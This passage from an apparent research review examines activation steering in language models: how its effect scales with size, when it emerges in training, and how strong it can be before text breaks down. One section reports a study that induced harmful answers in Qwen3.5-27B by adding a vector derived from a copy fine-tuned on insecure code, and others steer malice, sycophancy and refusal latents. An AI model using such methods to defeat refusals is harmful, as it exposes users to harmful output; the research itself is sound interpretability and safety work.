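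Even after the correction, a fixed layer and strength can mislead. Wu, Zhao and Chen counted a concept as passing if its vector raised the log-probability of the target words relative to a control, the control's own vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. They compared a setting chosen by hand, two-thirds of the way through the network with c = 1, with settings chosen separately for each model:

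| Qwen3 model | Share passing at the hand-picked setting | Share passing at chosen settings | Mean effect at chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

Steering appears to collapse in larger models at the hand-picked setting, although it appeared to grow under the raw procedure. The best layer was about 80% of the way through each of these models, so the hand-picked layer was too early in all of them. The best strength varied more. Some of the apparent collapse may also be noise, because the shares at the hand-picked setting seem to come from only eight concepts, in which case a difference between 0.50 and 0.25 would be only two concepts.

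How steerable a model appears also depends on the score. Suppose a push adds 2 to the log-odds of the same word in two models. The word's probability rises from 1% to about 7% in one model and from 20% to about 65% in the other. A model that already gives the target word a higher probability will therefore seem much easier to steer if the score is the rise in probability. Billa's comparison of Pythia models has this weakness too. Wu, Zhao and Chen's corrected score avoids it by comparing log-probabilities, but a large change in the relative odds of two words may have little effect on the text.

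To find which choice had produced the original trend, they kept this log-probability contrast as the score and varied the other two choices, the units (raw or corrected) and the setting (fixed or chosen). None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.02 to +0.62). With corrected units and a chosen setting, it was +0.31 (95% interval −2.87 to +4.05).

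They conclude that the apparent rise occurred only when all of the uncorrected choices were combined. This is slightly too strong. Correcting the units and the setting increased the estimated slope, and the trend lost significance only because the slope's interval became much wider. Changing the score alone also made the trend non-significant, but only just. The experiment shows that the original rise was not robust, but it does not show that the true slope is zero.

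### What remains after the correction

For their main estimate, Wu, Zhao and Chen used 24 concepts, including cities, people, animals and abstract ideas. They tried three layers and five strengths, from a quarter of the residual stream's norm to four times the norm. They chose the best combination on three-quarters of the concepts and scored it on the rest, rotating the groups until every concept had been held out. The effect was positive in all five Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. The estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

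The five mean effects average about 12, and the estimated rise with each doubling of model size is less than 3% of that average. The total rise from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters is about 1.4. The differences between neighbouring models are far larger, such as the fall from 17.2 to 6.9 between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. It comes from resampling the concepts, so it shows how much the slope might change with other concepts in the same five models, but it doesn't account for chance differences that make some trained models easier to steer than others. An ordinary regression on the five models' means gives nearly the same slope but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3, which is compatible with either a substantial rise or a substantial fall.

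The absence of a significant trend doesn't show that steering is equally effective at every size. Wu, Zhao and Chen say much the same, and estimate that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also point out that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, so even a clear trend might be due to something other than the number of parameters.

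Their results for all five families are similarly uneven:

| Family | Mean effect, with model size in brackets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B), 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B), 4.9 (32B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.1 (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B), 4.5 (70B) |
| Phi | 29.4 (3.8B), 17.8 (14B) |
| Mistral | 7.0 (8B), 5.5 (24B) |
| Gemma 2 | 21.0 (9B), 22.9 (27B) |

Steering still works in large models. The five models with at least 24 billion parameters all have effects clearly above zero. The lowest is 4.5 for Llama 70B, with an interval from 3.0 to 6.1. The researchers ran these models at reduced numerical precision to save memory, but when they tested Qwen3 32B at two levels of precision, the effects were similar (4.9 and 4.3).

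The table shows a smaller steering effect in the largest models, but this may be partly due to a narrower search. Llama falls from 11.0 at 8 billion parameters to 4.5 at 70 billion, and Qwen3 from 13.1 at 14 billion to 4.9 at 32 billion. In the large models, Wu, Zhao and Chen tried only two layers and three steering strengths. They included the depth that worked best in the smaller Qwen3 models, but left out the weakest and strongest settings. If a large model responds best to a strength of a quarter of the norm, they would have missed it and underestimated the effect. They sensibly use these results only to show that steering still works.

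Model family seems to matter at least as much as size. Among models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the mean effect ranges from 7.0 in Mistral to 21.0 in Gemma 2. Part of this variation may come from training stage, since the Qwen3 models are base models and the others in that comparison had instruction tuning. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation with three other steering methods. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and many showed no improvement or got worse.

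Some of the effect that Wu, Zhao and Chen measured could come from promoting particular words rather than the concept. They built the Paris vector partly from sentences containing the word "Paris", and their score measures the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel". They suggest building the vectors from descriptions that never name the concept, which would be a much better test of whether larger models are easier to steer towards a concept itself.

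### Tuning the push for each model

A researcher who wants to control a large model may care more about whether any push works than about how the model responds to a standard one, and the evidence on whether any push works is more encouraging. *VERS* (2026) takes a direction that shortens the written reasoning of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and transfers it to three larger models. The transfer requires a fitted map from the small model's activations to those of each larger model, and a separate strength for each.

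Steering saved about 30% of the tokens in the small model, and 31.9%, 30.2% and 35.1% in the models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Random directions sent through the same maps made the outputs 3.5 to 7.2% longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. The transferred direction also saved more than a difference-in-means vector built in the larger model, which saved 26.7% at 8 billion parameters and 25.9% at 30 billion.

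These savings don't show that steering at the same strength has the same effect at every model size, because the researchers tuned the strengths. They also counted a transfer as successful only if each saving was within five percentage points of the small model's. Total size is misleading here, since the two largest models are mixtures of experts that use only about 3 and 22 billion parameters per token. It is unclear whether the larger models reasoned as well with steering as without it. They answered 97.8 to 99.2% of the test questions correctly without steering, so the questions may be too easy to reveal even substantial damage to their reasoning.

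Some behaviours may be reliably steerable only in models above a certain size. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests vectors that change which software tool a model selects. Steering worked in every instruction-tuned model tested with at least 4 billion parameters, but unevenly in smaller ones. On one artificial list of tools, success rates were 81 to 100% in the larger group and 27 to 92% in the four smaller models. These ranges overlap, so 4 billion parameters isn't a sharp threshold, and success rates didn't always rise with model size above it.

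Instruction tuning also affected the results. Base models either responded weakly or lost accuracy at high steering strengths. Among the Gemma models above 270 million parameters, instruction-tuned models had the smallest advantage at 27 billion, where base models sometimes matched them. Researchers who mix small base models with large chat models could therefore mistake an effect of instruction tuning for an effect of size.

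Larger models may need more carefully chosen steering settings. In the experiments on low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B improved at almost every strength in their early and middle layers. The larger Llama and Gemma models, with 70 and 27 billion parameters, got much worse when the researchers chose the wrong vector or a bad combination of layer and strength. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* suggests that smaller models have more centralised pathways for text quality, but this is speculation. Larger models may also resist steering more. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* reports preliminary evidence that they more often correct an off-topic answer while steering is still being applied. Sensitivity to settings alone can make large models look harder to steer than they are, if researchers choose a setting that suits small models and use it for every model.

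### Scaling laws for models trained to be interpretable

All of these studies steer models trained without steering in mind. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, instead trains its models to use named concepts from the start. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that several properties of these models improve predictably with scale, based on the company's own measurements.

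Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the technical details. They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and inserted a concept module between the transformer and its output layer. The module splits the final activation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, u is a sum of vectors for other concepts the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

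The researchers tracked four properties. They measured the error in detecting labelled concepts and the overlap between the information in k and in u. They also measured the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts, which for a word with unembedding w is

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

Finally, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words that each concept promotes match its label.

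All four improved with training compute, both in models that predict the next word and in diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words. A fit based on compute alone explained 49–75% of the variation between training checkpoints. Treating model size and training data separately raised this to 62–94%. Increasing model size mainly improved concept detection and the separation of k from u, while adding data mainly improved the match with the labels.

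Madsen and colleagues then used the fits from smaller models to predict the properties of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters:

| Property | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between k and u | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share through concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
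| Match with labels | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the predictions were close. The overlap was better than the fit based on compute had predicted, but much worse than the fit based on size and data had predicted, even though the second fit explained the smaller models better. Guide Labs describes the overlap as better than predicted, which is true only of the first fit. Overlap also rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, when the researchers were masking more of the text and relying less on the correct concept labels. A smooth law fitted to smaller runs can easily miss such a change.

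None of the four properties measures how well steering works. The training procedure rewards low detection error, low overlap and a small remainder, so improvement in these three mostly shows that training is working as designed. A high share through concepts means that the concepts account for most of the word scores on ordinary text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will respond well when a researcher adds one of the vectors by hand.

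By the end of Steerling-8B's pretraining, about 85% of each prediction passed through the concepts, yet steering was still unreliable. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts on a late checkpoint, grading each output from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. Steering scored higher than prompting on presence (1.072 against 0.908) but much lower on quality (0.972 against 1.588). About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength.

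The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which had not included added concept vectors. They therefore introduced short training phases in which they added concept vectors and trained the model to activate the concept and produce words that express it. In a comparison of two otherwise matched runs, these phases raised the combined steering score from 1.088 to 1.189 with almost no change in general ability. They made this comparison only at 8 billion parameters, so Guide Labs' scaling laws do not yet include one for steering.

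## Whether features become readable before they affect output during training

Researchers can study whether detection and steering develop together by comparing finished models of different sizes or by following a single model through training. Developers of some open models release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test each checkpoint to see when a probe first detects a feature and when steering it first changes the output.

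Xun reports that features in the Pythia models become readable almost immediately in training, but that adding the probe's vector rarely changes the output. Xun calls this pattern lagged coupling. The experiment has serious weaknesses, and studies that scaled the added vector to the size of the activations found that steering works early in training.

### Three measures across the Pythia family

Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. The tests used four families of tasks, each with a designated answer. The first isolates the format of the answer, and the second adds competing cues to the prompt. In the third, the model's prior favours a different answer, and the fourth introduces related material that points to a wrong answer.

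The first measure is the AUROC of a linear probe on the residual stream. The second is the AUROC of the answer score (the designated answer's lead over the best alternative), which shows how much the output itself reveals about the feature. The third is how much the answer score changes when the probe's vector, rescaled to length 1, is added at the layer the probe reads, compared with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length.

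The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The other two measures behaved very differently:

| Parameters | Output AUROC at step 1,000 | Output AUROC at step 143,000 | Final steering effect, in standard deviations | Growth in headroom | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | – | – | −0.60 | 2.0 times | 0.004 |
| 410 million | – | – | +1.22 | 8.1 times | 0.006 |
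| 1 billion | 0.647 | 0.711 | +0.97 | 3.0 times | 0.006 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.534 | 0.968 | −0.56 | 46.9 times | 0.012 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.569 | 0.896 | +0.45 | 37.7 times | 0.029 |
| 12 billion | 0.524 | 0.909 | −0.56 | 56.8 times | 0.033 |

Steering had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, steering towards the answer made it less likely. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

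In 48 tests, about one result should exceed the threshold for a significant improvement (two standard deviations above zero) by chance. The improvement observed here recurred on a separate set of prompts, so it may not be pure luck, but the evidence for it is weak. The early harm is more believable because the effect was negative in all 12 tests at the first two checkpoints.

### What headroom measures

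Xun explains the gap with a quantity called headroom, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe's unit vector ŵ:

C = √(mean of (h·ŵ)²)

In the largest model, C grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. Adding ŵ had only a tiny effect throughout training, and at the final checkpoint it changed the answer score by only about 0.1% of C in each of the three largest models. Xun infers that, as training proceeds, the model represents the feature more strongly along this direction, while the later layers rely on it less in relative terms.

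However, headroom is a poor measure of how strongly the model represents a feature. If the component is 2.1 for one class and 2.2 for the other, C is about 2.15, but the classes differ by only 0.1. The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret because it is a change in output scores divided by a length in activation space.

The bigger problem is that the whole residual stream may have grown. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) found that the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers keep growing late in training, and attributes this to drift in a scale that normalisation makes arbitrary. Transformers like Pythia rescale the activation before each layer uses it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that this makes the next layer's computation depend far more on the activation's direction than on its size.

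If every activation became ten times as long during training, headroom would rise tenfold, although the feature would still make up the same share of the activation. A push of length 1 would then change the activation's direction only about a tenth as much. Growth in scale could therefore produce both of Xun's observations, the rising headroom and the missing effect. Dividing C by the norm of the residual stream would help settle this, but Xun doesn't report the norms.

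### Whether the push was large enough

Xun argues that the pushes were not too weak, because the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. But the study doesn't list those strengths, and without the norms we can't tell whether any of them was large. The comparison with random vectors doesn't help, because a push that is too small will do nothing in any direction.

We can roughly guess the norms by assuming that the probe's direction carries as much of the activation as an average direction does. The largest Pythia model has 5,120 dimensions, so the norm would be C multiplied by √5,120, or about 72C. That gives 2.7 at step 1,000 and 155 at the end of training. A push of length 1 would then be more than a third of the norm at step 1,000 and less than 1% of it at the end. The true norms could be quite different, but a push that shrank this much relative to the norm would fit both the early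 harm and the later lack of effect.

The relative size of a fixed-length steering vector also depends on the layer where it is added. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the residual stream at five layers of a Pythia model and found that its mean norm grew 3.7 times from the first of these layers to the last. Xun chose the layer separately for each combination of model, checkpoint and task.

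Xun's study could also have missed real effects in its two largest models, even effects nearly twice as large as any it found. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, which changes the odds of the designated answer against its best rival by less than 2%. The noise floor, the typical effect of a random push, was 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 in the one with 12 billion. Xun treats any effect below the noise floor as unresolved.

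This also casts doubt on the two significant results at 12 billion parameters, one harmful and one helpful. If the noise is normally distributed with a floor of 0.033, an effect of 0.016 is about a third of a standard deviation from zero, whereas Xun reports about 2.4 and 2.5 standard deviations. The noise may have been lower at those two checkpoints, since Xun gives only one floor per model, but the published figures are hard to reconcile.

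### Whether the probe found the feature

A near-perfect probe at step 1,000 is suspicious because the larger models' outputs contain almost no information about the answer then. The probe may be detecting a surface cue, such as a word or formatting that appears more often with one label. Xun reports no comparison with the raw input, shuffled labels or an untrained network, any of which could have revealed that problem.

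If the probe detects a surface cue, there is no lag to explain between the feature becoming readable and affecting output. The cue was available before training began, and nobody would expect steering along its direction to produce the right answer. A probe whose accuracy is already at its maximum when training starts also can't show when a feature forms.

Xun committed to two tests in advance and reported that both were indeterminate. The first was whether the onset of control shifts with model size. The slope was +0.24, with an interval from −0.60 to +0.87. The second was whether models progress steadily through a sequence of milestones as training continues. Three model sizes showed a trend and three did not, and about 35% of the individual series went backwards.

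Two of the study's other claims are weaker than they sound. Xun reports that reading came before control in all 11 eligible cases, but a case was eligible only if its milestones occurred in the expected order. The claim that the lag doesn't shrink with size rests on a slope whose interval runs from −0.72 to +0.44, so the lag could change substantially in either direction. A replication on OLMo-2 models found the same pattern at a smaller magnitude, but it covered only two sizes and, under rules set in advance, could be rated no better than "weak".

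Xun checked every weight file, a precaution worth copying, and found that a widely used copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia had identical weights under different checkpoint labels. Anyone who used that copy to study early training would have seen no change over the first 6,300 steps.

### A task on which the probe improves

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses a task that is much harder to solve from surface cues. Each prompt lists several pairs of words, such as "lock: balance", followed by some distracting words, and then asks for the partner of one of the paired words. The pairings are random in every prompt, so recognising the word in the question doesn't reveal the answer. With six pairs, guessing among the listed partners is right 17% of the time.

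In one experiment on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over training, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. The probe improved faster, but there was no clear sign that it began to improve first. The model's answers took an estimated 15% more training steps to start improving, with an interval from 21% fewer to 63% more. The probe was already better than guessing at the first checkpoint, so the experiment could have missed an earlier start to the probe's improvement.

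The researchers then tried to repair the model's wrong answers. They built a vector from the probe's weights, pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's answer, and added it at half the norm of the activation. For comparison, they also pushed towards the correct answer and in a random direction. These are the shares of wrong answers repaired:

| Model | Step | Push towards correct answer | Push towards probe's answer | Random push |
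|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

By step 8,000, the smaller model already responded strongly to the correct push, but the probe's errors limited the probe-guided repair. The probe-guided push and the correct push are identical whenever the probe is correct, so the gap of 61 percentage points between them means the probe was wrong on at least 61% of these failures. This is close to the opposite of lagged coupling, since steering worked before the probe was accurate enough to guide it. In the larger model, the response to the correct push also grew considerably after step 8,000, so that model itself probably became easier to steer.

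The layer differed between checkpoints, which could explain some of the change. A successful repair also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

A probe being right when the model is wrong also doesn't prove that the model discards the information on its way to the output. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses A, yet the correct answer can always be read from its scores. The researchers tested whether information was lost by training one decoder on the final activation and another on the scores of the candidate words. On the finished model's wrong answers, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, with no detectable advantage for the activation. Both decoders had few training examples, so a small advantage could still exist.

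### How early steering can work

Character traits can become steerable even earlier as a share of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 and built difference-in-means vectors for four traits, including malice and sycophancy. Some of the vectors changed the model's writing after 0.22% of pretraining. The effects were 3 to 10 times as large as those of random vectors or vectors built from shuffled labels. The method works only once the model can write coherent text expressing the trait, so steering may become possible before then.

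The difference from Xun's result may come largely from the size of the push. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set it to 0.3 to 0.5 times the residual stream's norm because the norm varies so much between checkpoints. The length of training matters too. OLMo-3 had been trained on about 13 billion tokens by this point. Pythia, which is trained on about 300 billion tokens in total, reaches 13 billion near step 6,000, not far from step 8,000, where the correct push already worked well in Pythia 1.4B.

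Other concepts seem to take much longer to become steerable. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to steer CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write angrily. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training and then improved sharply, although the model could express anger when prompted well before that. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and steering them was less reliable. Steering early checkpoints towards correct answers on reasoning questions made them less accurate.

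This is evidence that steering can lag behind a model's abilities, but not that it lags behind detection. The anger direction was barely distinguishable from noise before 48% of training and became clear in the upper layers at around 68%, when steering began to work. She and colleagues also used the same raw strength at every checkpoint, so a change in the norms could have shifted the point at which steering appeared to start working.

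Effects on output more plausibly lag behind detection in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which examines moral content. Probes reached nearly perfect accuracy at many layers by the middle of training, but the average effect of intervening on the activations grew from 0.01 to 7.95 over the whole run. The experiment was exploratory and had no controls, and its results may depend on the size of the intervention.

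After pretraining, the way a model uses a feature can also change while the feature remains detectable. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read activations from the text itself. Most of the change was in the activations after the text, where the model forms its answer. A developer could therefore see a stable probe score while the model's use of the feature changes.

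### Two Pythia results and the choice of direction

Xun and Billa seem to disagree about the fully trained Pythia models. Xun found no significant steering effect at any size. Billa found that more concepts aligned with the output as models grew, and that every larger model had a stronger average steering effect than the smallest one.

Xun added a probe vector of length 1 at the layer that the probe read, while Billa added the full difference in means and kept the layer with the largest effect. Billa gives the vector lengths for Gemma 2, where the vector for continents had a length of 112. If the Pythia vectors were similarly long, the difference in strength alone could explain the disagreement. The results therefore don't establish that the studies disagree because Xun chose a direction for its readability and Billa chose one that the output could use.

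Billa's own comparisons are better evidence against choosing a layer by readability, because they change only the layer and not the type of vector. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering Gemma 2 at the layer with the best probe accuracy raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best. The gap was smaller for geography (0.034 compared with 0.084) and slight for arithmetic (0.113 compared with 0.130). Steering at the layer where the concept aligned best with the output, excluding the final layer, achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect for every question type.

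Alignment with the output also helps in judging a steering vector. Billa passed each vector through the output layer to see which words it promoted. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the target word's score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the steering effect. Poor alignment also explains some failures. In Gemma 2, the vector for odd and even numbers ranked "odd" below 13,000th in the vocabulary, and steering with it had almost no effect, although a lens on the activations could often recover the right answer.

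These comparisons are a further reason to choose the layer and direction by their effect on the output rather than by probe accuracy. Xun's results are compatible with this advice, but adding vectors that were too small would have produced the same results. To separate the two explanations, someone could rerun the Pythia checkpoints with both the probe's vector and the difference in means, adding each at the same range of sizes, measured as fractions of the residual stream's norm.

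## How strongly a model can be steered before it resists or breaks down

Weak steering leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, and very strong steering turns its text into repetition or nonsense. The usable range lies between α₁, the minimum strength that produces the behaviour, and α₂, the largest strength at which the output is still coherent. Steering works only if α₁ is smaller than α₂. Otherwise the text becomes incoherent before the behaviour appears.

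The ratio α₂/α₁ is a convenient measure of the range because it has no units. Doubling the length of the steering vector halves both limits but leaves the ratio unchanged, which avoids the problem of comparing raw strengths between models. The ratio still depends on the layer, the direction, and how much of the target behaviour and how much coherence the researcher requires.

Normalisation is one likely reason for the upper limit. If a steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and twice as long, their sum is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the original activation. When the next layer rescales the sum to a standard length, the original activation's contribution shrinks to about 45% of its former size. Gemma 2 could still refuse questions coherently with a steering vector of about this size, but a strong enough one must leave too little of the original signal for coherent output.

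### A dose-response curve

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured both limits in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, which made it more willing to help with harmful requests of every kind. The steering vector was the average difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same prompts. They added it to the original model and counted the answers to 313 harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent:

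| Strength | Harmful and coherent answers | Mean coherence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | 94.05 |
| 2.5 | 37.38% | – |
| 3 | 12.78% | – |
| 5 | 0% | 4.30 |

At strength 1, the vector produced a single harmful answer. At strength 5 it produced none, but only because nearly all of the model's answers were incoherent (309 of 313). A researcher who tried only these two strengths would conclude that the vector doesn't work. The rate of harmful answers also depends on more than strength, since the paper's main experiment gives 23.3% for the same model and benchmark at strength 3.

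The lower limit can be sharp. In Galeone and colleagues' formatting experiment, Gemma's output flipped from one format to the other between steering strengths of 2.5 and 3.5.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* covers 1.4 million answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, steered towards 150 concepts. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As steering strength increased, the share of successful answers rose and then fell. The change from under-steered to over-steered was gradual for some concepts, but for others it happened within a narrow band of strengths, which leaves almost no usable range.

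Averaged over all the strengths tested, steering succeeded in 11 to 23% of answers, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages depend on which strengths the researchers included, so they understate what a well-chosen strength can do. Steering succeeded less often for surface features such as emojis and capital letters (7 to 15%) than for personas, topics and ways of organising an answer (13 to 30%). However, Subbiah and colleagues were able to steer capitals and bullet points well, perhaps because they tuned the layer and strength for each trait.

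The outcome is often predictable from the first few words. The researchers trained a classifier on the differences between steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens. It predicted the three labels for unfamiliar concepts with an average F1 score of about 0.7. Over-steering was the easiest to predict. A developer could therefore search for a good steering strength without generating every answer in full.

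### What steering costs in capability

A steered model may write fluently and still reason worse, so checking only for coherent text can miss damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) sets a limit on the damage, then looks for the steering strength that changes behaviour most within that limit. It tests four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gives 56 combinations.

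For each combination, Raj chose the layer by its effect on behaviour and then chose the strength. Accuracy on three general benchmarks was allowed to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and the worst value in the 95% interval had to meet the limit. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Still usable on new questions | Share that survived |
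|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour on new questions, but only nine stayed within the allowed loss. Some of these failures are probably due to sampling error. If steering corrected 2% of 1,500 answers and made another 2% wrong, the true loss would be zero, but the uncertainty interval would extend to a loss of about one percentage point, so a harmless setting could easily fail. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to this uncertainty.

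Other capabilities declined more than the three protected ones. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points, though only 14 of the 56 drops were individually distinguishable from zero because there were only 64 problems. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%, and prediction worsened as the push grew stronger relative to the residual stream. The usable range of steering strengths therefore depends on which capabilities the researcher checks.

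How strongly a model can be steered also depends on how the researcher measures the behaviour. Raj chose the settings using questions with two possible answers, where steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. In free text, a language model rated how strongly each behaviour appeared, from 0 to 4. Sycophancy went from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered, and steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal. When the goal is to change free text, the steering strength should therefore be tuned on free text.

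### Predicting which features steer cheaply

Testing many strengths on every feature takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand which features need only weak steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the minimum steering strength for SAE latents that affect refusal. They defined this as the smallest coefficient, from a fixed list up to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points.

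Their predictor needs only the SAE's weights. For each latent, they averaged the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the 50 most similar decoder vectors. Latents with a higher average tended to need less steering strength. They suggest this is because a push along one vector also moves the activation along similar ones, and the effects add up when those vectors also promote refusal. For example, if two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 4 along the first is also a push of 2 along the second.

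The rank correlation between crowding and minimum steering strength was −0.29 at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model and −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter one. Crowding can therefore be used to decide which latents to try first, but not to set a strength, because it explained almost none of the variation in the strength itself. In a Qwen model, crowding predicted whether a latent could be steered but not how much strength it needed.

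Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects. If a latent is easy to steer because the push spreads to its neighbours, steering it may also have less specific effects than steering an isolated latent.

Layer depth could explain the whole difference in steerability they report between the two Gemma models. They describe the larger model as much more steerable because only 3% of its latents never reached the threshold at layer 20, compared with 12% in the smaller model, though the median minimum strength was 3 in both. Layer 20 is 48% of the way through the larger model and 77% of the way through the smaller one. At layer 36 of the larger model, 86% of the way through, 46% of latents never reached the threshold.

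### Whether the usable range narrows in larger models

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal online post from 2026, argues that the range of usable steering strengths will close as models improve. More capable models may recover better from weak steering, which would raise the minimum strength needed, but strong steering will still damage them. If the minimum strength needed reaches the strength that causes damage, no strength will work.

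The aim of one experiment was to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes answer "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in two versions of a sentence, one calling the caracara an owl and the other a hawk. The steered models also attempted five simple Python problems, to measure how much steering damaged their abilities.

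The smaller models answered "owl" and could still write code over a range of steering strengths. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave this wrong answer. Among the three smaller models, the range also narrowed with model size on two other questions, about a capital city and a planet, although the planet answer was easier to steer than the others.

The post and its comments give several reasons not to generalise. The post used the simplest kind of steering, with one vector, and commenters recommended using more layers and more varied questions. One commenter had tried a method that works on the weights instead, and saw no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The capability score was also based on only five coding problems, so a single failure moves it by 20 points.

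The target was also unusually hard. The author suspects that larger models recall a well-known fact through more layers and with more redundancy, so a single vector is less likely to override it. That would make it harder to steer larger models towards false facts, but not towards a different tone or language. Roy and colleagues failed to correct wrong answers, which also suggests that facts are a poor target for steering.

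Another problem is that the vector came from the activations at the word "owl", where the model is already predicting the next word. The vector may therefore promote the words that usually follow "owl", as Arad and colleagues found for some latents that detect a word. For the caracara question, it also pushed away from "hawk", although the answer it had to displace was "falcon".

A comparison of two Llama models points the other way. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that picks SAE latents and their strengths from a description such as "be funny". They applied 14 descriptions to 171 multiple-choice questions and compared the results with putting the same description in the prompt:

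| Model | Method | Behaviour (0 to 5) | Coherence (up to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

With neither method, the behaviour scores were 2.78 for the smaller model and 3.09 for the larger one, so Auto Steer raised them by 0.56 and 0.48. The effect on behaviour was slightly smaller in the larger model, but coherence fell less than half as much, and accuracy also fell less. These results are hard to reconcile with a steering range that always narrows with model size. They don't show that the range widens, however, because the tool chose its own latents and strengths for each model, and the two models come from different releases.

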